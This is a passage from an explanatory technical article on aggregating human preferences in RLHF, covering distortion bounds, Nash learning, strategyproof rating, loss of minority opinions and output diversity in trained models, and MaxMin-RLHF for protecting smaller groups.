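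They tested both on Anthropic's public data, where raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data has no information about which standard applied to each comparison. In the bell-curve version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. So the method detected the hidden standard without labels for it.

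The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into helping with something harmful. One answer in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The cautious score in the table is the score that an answer has a 99% chance of exceeding under its predicted distribution.

| Reward model | Training data | Scores the harmful answer higher | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
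|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 30.5–32.1% | 66.2–68.4% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4–20.3% | 66.2–66.4% |

The improvement comes entirely from the caution, since the distributional models' average scores did worse than an ordinary reward model. Under a cautious score, a low rating on one standard, or from one group of people, works something like a veto. This makes sense for dangerous requests, but on matters of taste it would favour answers that nobody minds over answers that many people love. The method also can't recover the lost information about how strongly people feel, because the impossibility proof covers its average scores too.

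### How bad can the average get?

To measure the damage, Gölz and colleagues borrowed the idea of distortion from the theory of voting. They give every person a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and let each person choose by their own Bradley–Terry model with a shared κ. A method's distortion is

(best achievable average utility) / (average utility the trained model delivers),

for whichever population makes this ratio largest, with unlimited data. If there is a limit on KL divergence from the reference model, "achievable" means achievable within that limit. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that people could get as little as a fifth of the possible benefit.

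Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose there are many answers and κ is 10. One special answer is worth 1 to about 4.8% of people and nothing to the rest. Every other answer is worth 0.01 to the other 95.2% and nothing to the 4.8%. When people compare the special answer with an ordinary one, the 4.8% almost always choose the special answer, and the rest choose the ordinary one slightly more often than not. These effects cancel, so every comparison in the data comes out 50/50. No method can identify the special answer from this data, even though its average utility is 0.048, five times that of any other.

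In general, the unavoidable distortion is

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)),

or about κ/2 when κ is large. This holds for every method if each rater supplies one comparison. If raters supply several, a cleverer method might find the special answer from patterns in each person's choices. The bound still holds, however, for methods that rarely choose an answer that loses to all the others, which include RLHF. To get a realistic κ, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a person picks the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time. Then κ is log 99, or about 4.6, and the unavoidable distortion is 2.34.

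The ratio depends on where the utility scale starts, which comparisons can't reveal. If the majority in the 80/20 example value A at 0.1 and B at 0, and the minority value A at 0 and B at 1, the average utilities are 0.08 for A and 0.20 for B, so always choosing A has a ratio of 2.5. If the majority instead value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, everyone would make the same choices, but the averages are 0.48 and 0.60, and the ratio is 1.25.

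### The exponential worst case

With no limit on KL divergence, RLHF trains the model to put all its probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that the worst-case distortion is then between about κ and κ²/4. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with κ. The same results hold for DPO.

Their proof uses three answers, here with numbers for κ = 10:

| Answer | Utility for the majority (99.98%) | Utility for the minority (0.02%) | Average utility | Wins against c |
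|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.022% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.025% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 | – |

Almost everyone prefers c, so a and b both nearly always lose to it. But b loses slightly less often, because the tiny minority always choose b over c, while the majority's mild liking for a rarely leads them to choose it over c. Suppose also that a and b are each compared with c a million times for every time they are compared with each other. A single set of scores can't fit all these results, so the reward model fits the common comparisons with c and scores b above a. In direct comparisons a would beat b about 73% of the time, but these are too rare to change the ranking.

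This would do no harm if the trained model could give c. But in the example, the reference model almost never gives c, and the KL limit lets training shift probability freely between a and b but not to c. Training therefore moves nearly all the probability to b, whose average utility is 1/500 of a's.

The example requires extreme conditions. The reward model scores b only about 0.09 higher than a, so with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, b would get about 72% of the probability rather than nearly all of it. At β = 0.01, a would get almost none compared with b, but the reward model scores c about 8.3 higher than b, so c would get almost all the probability unless its probability under the reference model were below roughly one in 10³⁶⁰. The theorem is correct because it allows arbitrarily small probabilities, but developers are unlikely to encounter this case.

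If the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any value of κ. Gölz and colleagues point out that this may also matter for public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Chatbot Arena fits a single Bradley–Terry model to the votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, again including Haghtalab, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution of answers in the comparisons and the distribution of the reference model's answers. The paper studies RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards. In what it calls a representative regime, the distortion of this capped RLHF grows roughly as κ·B, where B limits how far apart the two distributions can be, measured by the logarithm of the ratio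 of their probabilities. When the distributions match, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible.

This favours developers who collect comparisons of their own reference model's answers, because the mismatch is larger for those who download a public dataset of other models' answers. Even so, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

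### Nash learning from human feedback

Another way to avoid the exponential case is to do without a single score for each answer. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes two answers and predicts how often people would choose the first over the second. They then look for the language model that does best against its strongest rival:

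π* = the π that maximises min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

In this game, two language models compete to write the answer that people prefer. The solution, called a Nash equilibrium, is a model that no rival beats more than half the time.

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference between RLHF and the Nash solution with three groups making up 32, 34 and 34% of a population. Each group cares about only one comparison. Together their preferences form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and each of the three answers beats one of the others about two thirds of the time. Without a penalty, RLHF gives the same answer every time, and a slight change in the size of the groups changes which answer that is. The Nash solution gives the three answers 34, 34 and 32% of the time, and these percentages change only slightly when the group sizes do.

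When preferences don't form a cycle, the Nash solution can be as one-sided as RLHF. If a majority prefers one answer to each alternative, the Nash solution without a penalty always gives that answer. It would always recommend coffee in the drinks example, and it would still choose A in the 80/20 example. It doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so a 51% majority can still decide the answer every time.

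Gölz and colleagues nevertheless prove that its distortion equals the unavoidable minimum, with or without a KL limit. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, with a slope of 1/4, and flattens as the gap in utility grows. For any person, whose utilities all lie between 0 and 1, this gives

P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ κ·[u(x)/4 − ℓ·u(y)], where ℓ = (σ(κ) − 1/2)/κ.

The right side is linear in the utilities, so the inequality still holds after averaging over everyone. Now let x come from the Nash solution and y from the model with the highest average utility. The Nash solution wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left side is at least zero, and therefore

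(average utility of the best model) / (average utility of the Nash solution) ≤ 1/(4ℓ).

This is another way to express the unavoidable distortion. The proof works because the best model is one of the possible rivals in the game. RLHF has no such guarantee because its scores depend on which answers happened to be compared.

The method takes more computation because training needs two answers to each prompt, one from the model and one from an opponent, and the preference model has to process both. Standard ways of solving such games often converge only if they average over all past strategies, which would mean storing many copies of a large language model. Munos and colleagues avoid this by using a blend of the current and initial models as the opponent. They prove that the method converges when the model is a simple table of probabilities, and they tried a neural-network version on summarizing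 Reddit posts. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives convergence guarantees for a simpler method, in which a model competes against itself, but identifies a possible instability and adds a step to correct it.

### How large are typical losses?

A worst case shows what could happen with the least favourable population. Estimating what usually happens requires knowing people's utilities, which ordinary preference data don't record. Two studies worked around this, one using simulated people and the other partly using human ratings.

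Aouad and colleagues built 200 simulated people from the survey answers of real Americans. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate each person's utilities and the true average utility of each answer. Standard reward fitting gave the higher reward to the answer with the lower average utility in about 12 to 13% of pairs.

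Their method, the sign estimator, reduced this to about 8%. It trains the reward model only to predict which answer in each pair is more popular, not by how much. They prove that this ranks answers correctly when people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. A small group with strong feelings breaks that symmetry, so the method would still choose A in the 80/20 example.

The simulated people also disagreed less than real people might. Their probabilities of choosing an answer differed by only about 10 percentage points on average, perhaps because a single language model simulated them all. When the researchers increased the disagreement artificially, the sign estimator's advantage grew. A count of misjudged pairs also does not show how much utility people lost, since many of those pairs may have been nearly tied.

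Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They rescaled the ratings and treated them as utilities, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured the results on held-out people. They calculated distortion for the whole population and for five overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home, and recorded the worst of the six values.

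For Nash learning, the worst distortion among the six groups in the coffee study averaged 1.28 when people always chose the coffee they had rated higher. The theory gives no guarantee in that case, because the bound grows without limit as κ does. At κ = 4, where the bound is 2.07, the worst distortion averaged 1.27. The whole population is one of the six groups, so its own distortion can't have averaged more than 1.28. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" in the role of various people. The worst distortion averaged 1.36 when the higher-rated answer was always chosen and 1.32 at κ = 4.

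These losses are much smaller than the worst cases, but the evidence is thin. The choice of a coffee matters little to most people, whereas a poor student may depend on information about a grant. Brodkey and colleagues also did not test standard RLHF. In the coffee study, even choosing among the four coffees at random gave a worst distortion of 1.12. Nash learning improved the average for the whole population but left several groups worse off than random choice did.

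### Raters who misreport

So far, every rater has answered honestly. But under the Borda count, a rater who wants to influence the model may do better by lying. In the drinks example, the 45% who like coffee best and water least could claim to prefer water to tea. If just over 20% of all raters told this lie, tea would win fewer than 70% of its comparisons with water, and coffee would overtake tea.

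People can exaggerate their preferences even when comparing only two answers. In the 80/20 example, the majority pick A only 73% of the time when they answer honestly, which shows that their preference is weak. If they always picked A, that information would be lost, and A's share of wins would rise from 58.5% to 80%. The minority couldn't offset this by exaggerating too, because they already pick B almost every time.

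*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods designed for raters with different values can also be manipulated. One such method estimates a separate reward for each rater and maximises the average. Suppose one rater cares only about humour and another only about accuracy. Answer A scores ½ on both, while answer B scores ¾ on humour and 0 on accuracy. If both raters report honestly, the method picks A, which has a total utility of 1 against ¾ for B. If the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy as much as they like humour, A's apparent total falls to ½ and the method picks B. The first rater's utility then rises from ½ to ¾, while the second's falls from ½ to 0.

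When a training method estimates how strongly each rater feels, a single liar among any number of raters can, in the worst case, destroy almost all the benefit by claiming to care intensely about something that matters to nobody. Ordinary RLHF limits a liar's influence to their share of the comparisons, but that share can be substantial when about 20 people supply most of the data, as they did for Anthropic in 2022.

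A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method with k raters may deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable utility. The proof uses a voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must follow one voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among such rules. Suppose each rater has a different favourite that is worthless to everyone else, and all of them like the same second choice almost as much as their favourite. A rule that follows one rater would choose that rater's favourite, which pleases nobody else, instead of the second choice that would please everyone.

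They avoid this result by adding assumptions. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, then takes the median across raters for each feature, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. If three raters give humour weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the third changes theirs to 100, the average jumps from 0.3 to 33.5 but the median stays at 0.3. As each rater supplies more comparisons, the possible gain from lying shrinks towards zero.

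The assumptions are demanding because each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the developer must be able to adjust every feature independently, so that making an answer funnier never makes it less accurate. Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the result approaches the best average utility as the number of raters grows, but their proof treats the median as close to the average, which isn't generally true when opinions are lopsided. In the 80/20 example, the median preference is 0.1 in favour of A and the average is 0.12 in favour of B, and adding more raters doesn't bring them closer together. The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far people are from the middle, but this means it also doesn't reflect how strongly the minority really feels.

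## Do trained models lose minority views and variety in practice?

The mathematics describes ideal training, which real training never quite reaches, so researchers test trained models directly. They either compare a model's answers to survey questions with real people's answers, or have a model answer one prompt many times and measure how much its answers differ. The two methods can give opposite results. A model that always gave the most popular answer would agree with as many people as possible but would never give a minority's answer. A model that wrote a hundred differently worded essays against the death penalty would score well on some measures of variety, even though every essay took the same side.

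### Opinion surveys

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each option, and compared these probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. For a question with N options in order, from "a great deal" to "not at all", the match is

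1 − W/(N − 1),

averaged over all the questions. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement that would turn one set of answers into the other, where moving every answer by one option counts as 1. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal" to a question with four options. A model that always gives the next option scores 0.67, and a model that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

Each of the 60 groups matched the general public better than any model did. The table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained on human feedback.

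| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The feedback-trained model matched every group less well, and the match fell most for conservatives and people on low incomes. It typically gave over 99% of the probability to a single option. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which exaggerates Democratic opinion. Amplification would produce this pattern, and concentrating on one option can lower the match with all groups at once. But AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the base models, and neither company had fully described its training, so these are not clean before-and-after comparisons.

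Random guessing also inflates a model's score. If people split evenly between the two ends of a four-option scale, a model that always picks one end scores 0.5, while one that picks at random scores 0.83. This may be why ada, the smallest base model, had the highest score with every political and income group. Part of the apparent damage from feedback training could be the loss of random guessing.

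Santurkar and colleagues' results held up when they reworded the prompts and reordered the options, but they couldn't check whether the same opinions would appear in conversation. The models declined to answer only 1–2% of the multiple-choice questions, although developers encourage assistants not to take sides on contentious issues. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) give another reason for caution in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They trained models to favour one side of a dispute about values. Some of these models would no longer pick the other side's option when told to, but could still argue for that side in free text.

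### Dialects, languages and countries

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, followed open models through successive stages of training. In one test, the model read transcripts of a game in which a player gives hints about a secret word, and had to guess the word. The players spoke American, Nigerian or Indian English. The base model Mistral guessed correctly about 8% of the time in each dialect. In one version, supervised tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, added 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. The gap between dialects widened from about 1 point before tuning to 17 in the worst case. Preference training then changed little, apart from making one model significantly better at American English.

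Tuning helped with other languages, even though the developers were mainly aiming at English. It significantly improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested and significantly worsened it in none. Ryan and colleagues credit the supervised examples for much of the improvement. About 13% of the examples for one model, Tülu 2, were in languages other than English, apparently by accident, and the model also became better at answering questions in most languages. Zephyr, whose examples were 99.9% English, became significantly worse at answering questions in six of the nine.

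On 245 survey questions asked in seven countries, all the tuned models moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Llama 2 was 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, while Llama 2 Chat was 3.5 points closer to Americans. The models' relative agreement with Germans, Brazilians and Australians barely changed. Of the four chat models, only Llama 2 Chat was trained on human preferences, and the other three were trained on preferences from GPT-4. Meta never released the version of Llama 2 Chat from before preference training, so the study can't show whether human ratings caused the shift.

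A bias in the reward model doesn't always carry over to the language model. The reward model used to train Starling, another of the four, ranked the United States above 99.4% of other countries on questions such as which has the best flag. But Starling ranked countries much as its base model did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference training had included few questions of this kind.

### Variety in repeated answers

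In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured their variety in three ways. First, they counted distinct runs of words. Second, they converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and took 1 minus the average similarity between embeddings. Third, they used a classifier to check how often sentences from different answers contradicted or implied each other.

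A model trained by RLHF gave much less varied answers to any one prompt than the supervised model it started from. Its answers to different prompts also became more alike on some measures, though this effect was smaller. But it performed better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The models had 7 billion parameters and the preferences came from people, so this is one of the more direct tests of how human preference data affect a model.

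Training can appear to increase or reduce variety, depending on the measure. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared stories by a base model with stories by its fully trained reasoning version. The trained version's stories varied more in wording (0.80, up from 0.23) but less in meaning (0.20, down from 0.54).

Different companies' models also resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, taken from about 26,000 that people had made to chatbots. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. Between different models, it averaged 0.71 to 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used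 the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a phone case. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, which could be shared pretraining text, similar tuning or companies training on each other's output.

The researchers also collected 25 human judgements for each answer or pair of answers, and people often disagreed about which was better. Reward models tracked the average human rating less well when answers were close in quality or people disagreed about them. Some of that drop is statistical, because any correlation weakens when the items compared are nearly equal.

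Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as their comparison, and the similarity of those is naturally very low. Schaeffer and colleagues used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20–32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Neither team collected answers written by people, which would show how much of the remaining similarity is peculiar to models.

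They also re-examined the best-known example, in which models asked for a metaphor about time supposedly gave two kinds of answer, rivers and weavers. In a set of the original answers, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% to weaving. With 15 newer models, 81% of answers included a river. The original description was therefore inaccurate, but the concern about lost variety largely remains, since one dominant answer is less variety than two. Changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of answers, which is more hopeful because it shows that the models can still give others.

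Models' answers were still concentrated in 2026. *The One-Word Census* (2026) covers 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 96 categories of answer. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all the models' replies. People asked for one word would also favour some answers, so this figure is better evidence of agreement among models than of lost variety.

### When the answers to choose from are all alike

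Similar answers are also a problem for collecting preferences, because raters normally choose between answers that models wrote. A team at Meta studied how this affects the data in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture: The Community Alignment Dataset* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025). They first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four answers. The researchers had prepared three of them, one balanced and two representing opposite values, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer.

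The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" values (individual autonomy). A choice scored 0 for the traditional or survival answer, 0.5 for the balanced one and 1 for the secular or self-expression one, and each person's choices were averaged. In every country, people's scores spread widely around the middle. When 21 leading models answered the same prompts freely in English, almost all their scores fell in the secular, self-expression corner. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

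Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions, not the share who liked the answers.

The comparison probably exaggerates how varied people are. A person typically saw about seven prompts on each dimension, so luck affects their average. If people chose among the three prepared answers at random, about a quarter would score below 0.3 or above 0.7 on a given dimension. The researchers also designed the prepared answers to cover the range, while the models generated their own. The analysis left out every choice of the Llama default. None of this explains why the models cluster in one corner when people centre on the middle.

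The more important result for anyone collecting preference data is that when a model wrote four candidate answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature didn't consistently help.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If every answer the model offers is secular, a religious rater can only choose the one they dislike least. Their choice then looks like anyone else's, and recruiting more religious raters won't reveal what they wanted. If each answer independently has a 4% chance of being religious, a set of four will include a religious answer about 15% of the time, and a pair will include both a religious and a secular answer less than 8% of the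 time.

Their remedy is to have one model write all four answers together, instructing it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The method raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, though the prompt mentioned neither.

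To test whether deliberately varied candidate responses help training, the researchers used prompts from PRISM to try to teach two Llama models each of the four values in turn. They used in-context examples, supervised tuning, DPO and GRPO. When the candidates were written independently, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the original model only about half the time, no better than chance. Using PRISM's own answers, which came from 21 different models, didn't fix this. When a single model produced deliberately varied candidates, the fine-tuned models expressed the value more strongly in about 70–90% of comparisons.

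In these training experiments, a judge based on GPT-4o, rather than people, picked the answer that better fitted the chosen value, and the same judge scored the results. This is a reasonable way to show that a preference can't be learned from candidate answers that never differ on it. It doesn't show that religious people would like the answers of the model trained for traditional values, or that a language model's version of "diverse values" covers what real minorities want.

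The team then used varied candidate responses to collect the Community Alignment dataset, a public set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions on a single prompt differ, which they can't do with Anthropic's older public data. The median person supplied 67 comparisons, and 44% of the comparisons include a written explanation. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour.

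Varied candidate responses make minority preferences visible in the data, but training on a single reward can still amplify the majority's preferences. The experiments avoided this problem by training a separate model for each value.

### Which stage of training narrows the answers?

Kirk and colleagues measured the loss of variety starting from the supervised model, so the loss they found came from preference training. Karouzos and colleagues started earlier, from the base model of Olmo 3, an open family whose developers released the model from every stage of training. They measured variety in meaning across 15 tasks. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

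| Version | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised tuning caused most of the loss of variety. The Think version lost the most at that stage, probably because its examples came from only two other models. Compared with Think, DPO removed much more variety from Instruct, which had more left to lose. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced variety only slightly on average.

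Some of the lost variety was worthless, because base models make more varied mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a coding task and 83% on a test of following instructions. This method can't be used on questions of value, which have no correct answers. On prompts from PRISM, Think's answers became 78% less varied in meaning, although they still often contradicted each other. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different viewpoints or confusion.

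Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured opinions rather than variety. They gave Llama and Qwen models 550 open-ended questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised tuning shifted the models' positions early and sharply. In one case, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. Preference training usually shifted them less, which the researchers attribute to the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tending to express similar values. When they built a dataset in which the two answers expressed different values, preference training could change the model's position.

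The size of the effect varied by method. On climate change, DPO moved no stance by more than 0.10, but PPO raised support by 0.20 and SimPO, a method related to DPO, raised it by 0.27. The PPO and SimPO shifts are substantial given that the data had little contrast in values.

Still, the explanation is consistent with the mathematics and with the Community Alignment results. Preference data with little contrast tend to preserve whatever supervised tuning has already taught. This evidence does not show that human preference data are harmless. The preferences in the Olmo experiments and those behind the shifts on climate change came largely from AI models, and Kirk and colleagues found a large loss of variety with human preferences.

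Pretraining seems to contribute less to the loss of variety, since base models give the most varied answers, but it still affects which opinions a model favours. The effect of safety rules is hard to isolate. The jump in neutral answers that Bhatia and colleagues found came from training models to imitate conversations with GPT-3.5, which they say tended towards refusal and neutrality. One company's caution can therefore spread to other developers' models through supervised tuning. This caution makes answers more uniform, but a neutral answer about immigration doesn't take the majority's side, and many users may prefer it.

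A narrow default may matter less if users can ask for something else. Current models retain a good deal of knowledge about what different groups think. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimated survey results and got the direction of 79–83% of group differences right, counting an estimate of no difference as half right. However, estimating a percentage is easier than writing as a member of the group would, and *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) argues that base models are better suited to that kind of writing.

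Dierking and colleagues tested whether one-sided training makes a model harder to steer. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours individual choice and one that favours the group, and trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side. The models soon chose that side by default, even on topics they had not seen in training. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when the prompt explicitly asked for the other side. A weaker KL penalty made this worse in both RLHF and DPO. The preferences in most of these runs were unanimous, which real data rarely are, so the experiment shows how the damage can happen but doesn't measure its extent in deployed models.

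The models failed to follow the instruction mostly because they could no longer tell which answer belonged to which side, not because they were refusing. After the researchers trained them only to recognise this, the models regained much of their lost ability to adopt the other side's view, but their default answers stayed largely one-sided.

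## Can training be made to protect smaller groups?

Pooling everyone's judgements mixes a minority's preferences into the total before training begins. Some methods keep groups separate for longer. Most of these fit a separate reward to each group's choices and then combine the rewards, while still penalising departure from the reference model. Entropy-based methods and Nash learning don't separate groups, because they start from the share of all raters who prefer each answer.

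### Maximising the reward of the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) begins by inferring the groups from the raters' choices. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with that many reward models. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices together. It then refits each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. This requires a record of which rater made each choice, but not of anyone's age, religion or politics.

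The language model then learns to maximise

min over groups u of E[r_u(x,y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where r_u is the reward fitted to group u. At each step, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward under the current model, finds the lowest, and makes one PPO update towards that group's reward. Once that group has caught up, another may have the lowest reward, so the updates can alternate between groups.

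An example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, supplies rewards for two equally large groups and three answers, here renamed as drinks:

| Drink | Group A | Group B | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Tea | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Water | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without a KL penalty, maximising the average means always recommending tea, which group A dislikes. If the model must always give the same answer, water is the best choice for the worst-off group, though it is nobody's favourite. But a language model can vary its answers. If it recommends coffee 8 times in 11 and tea the other 3 times, both groups get an average of 4.64, which is better than either gets with water.

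| Rule | Recommendation | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Tea | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Best for the worst-off, one drink only | Water | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Best for the worst-off, drinks may vary | Coffee 73%, tea 27% | 4.64 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| Highest average, with at least 3 for each group | Coffee 40%, tea 60% | 3 | 6.6 | 4.8 |

Adding a penalty of β = 0.1 with an even reference model barely changes the 73/27 mixture. With this penalty, the solution has the same form as in ordinary RLHF, except that the score is a weighted average of the groups' rewards (55% for A and 45% for B). MaxMin-RLHF therefore changes how much each group counts, but the exponent 1/β still amplifies differences in the weighted score.

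The rule does not depend on group size. If group A were only 1% of the population, the mixture would stay the same, and the reward for the other 99% would drop from 9 to 4.64 to help group A, cutting average reward by almost half. The last row of the table shows a compromise. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) studies this kind of compromise, in which training maximises a target population's benefit while guaranteeing a protected group a minimum that someone has to choose.

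### What comparisons can't say about who is worst off

Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero, so a developer could add 5 to all of group A's rewards. Group B would then look worse off, and coffee's share in the max-min mixture would fall from 73% to 27%. If the developer instead set each group's zero at its average reward under an even reference model, coffee's share would be 58%. All three versions of the rewards fit the comparisons equally well.

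Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine the groups' rewards that ranks answers the same regardless of what constants the developer adds to them. They favour the plain average as the natural choice but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

This is a serious objection to MaxMin-RLHF, though not to the idea of helping the worst-off. A developer needs further evidence or a convention to compare how well off different groups are. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) avoids the problem by assuming a form for the reward that fixes the constants. The calculation is then well defined, but a reward of 4 may still not mean the same for both groups.

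### How well it worked

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a model trained on a single reward must fall short of the ideal model for a group with distinctive preferences, and that the shortfall grows as the group's share shrinks. The last step of the proof omits a square, so the stated minimum shortfall is too large, but the direction of the result holds.

The main experiments used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. One group wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. With equal numbers of raters, a single reward model correctly predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

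The clustering step put all 60 training raters, who were split evenly between two groups, in the right group after four rounds. The researchers then used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentage of wins for each group, starting with the group that was larger in the 10-to-1 test.

| What the groups wanted | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
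|---|---|---|---|
| Simple or expert answers | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise or thorough answers | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly or unfriendly answers | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF beat the 10-to-1 model by 10 to 15 points for the smaller group, with no visible loss for the larger one. But it appears to have learned from equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison, and there the second group gained only 2 to 8 points. With just 50 test questions, each question is worth 2 points. Oddly, one model also pleased both people who wanted simple answers and people who wanted answers only an expert could follow. Perhaps training improved the answers in ways both groups liked, in which case the test provides little evidence about real conflicts.

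The method also takes a lot of compute. *MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative that takes less, attributes this to training several reward models and running reinforcement learning, and adds that training is unstable when the objectives conflict.

### Small groups supply little data

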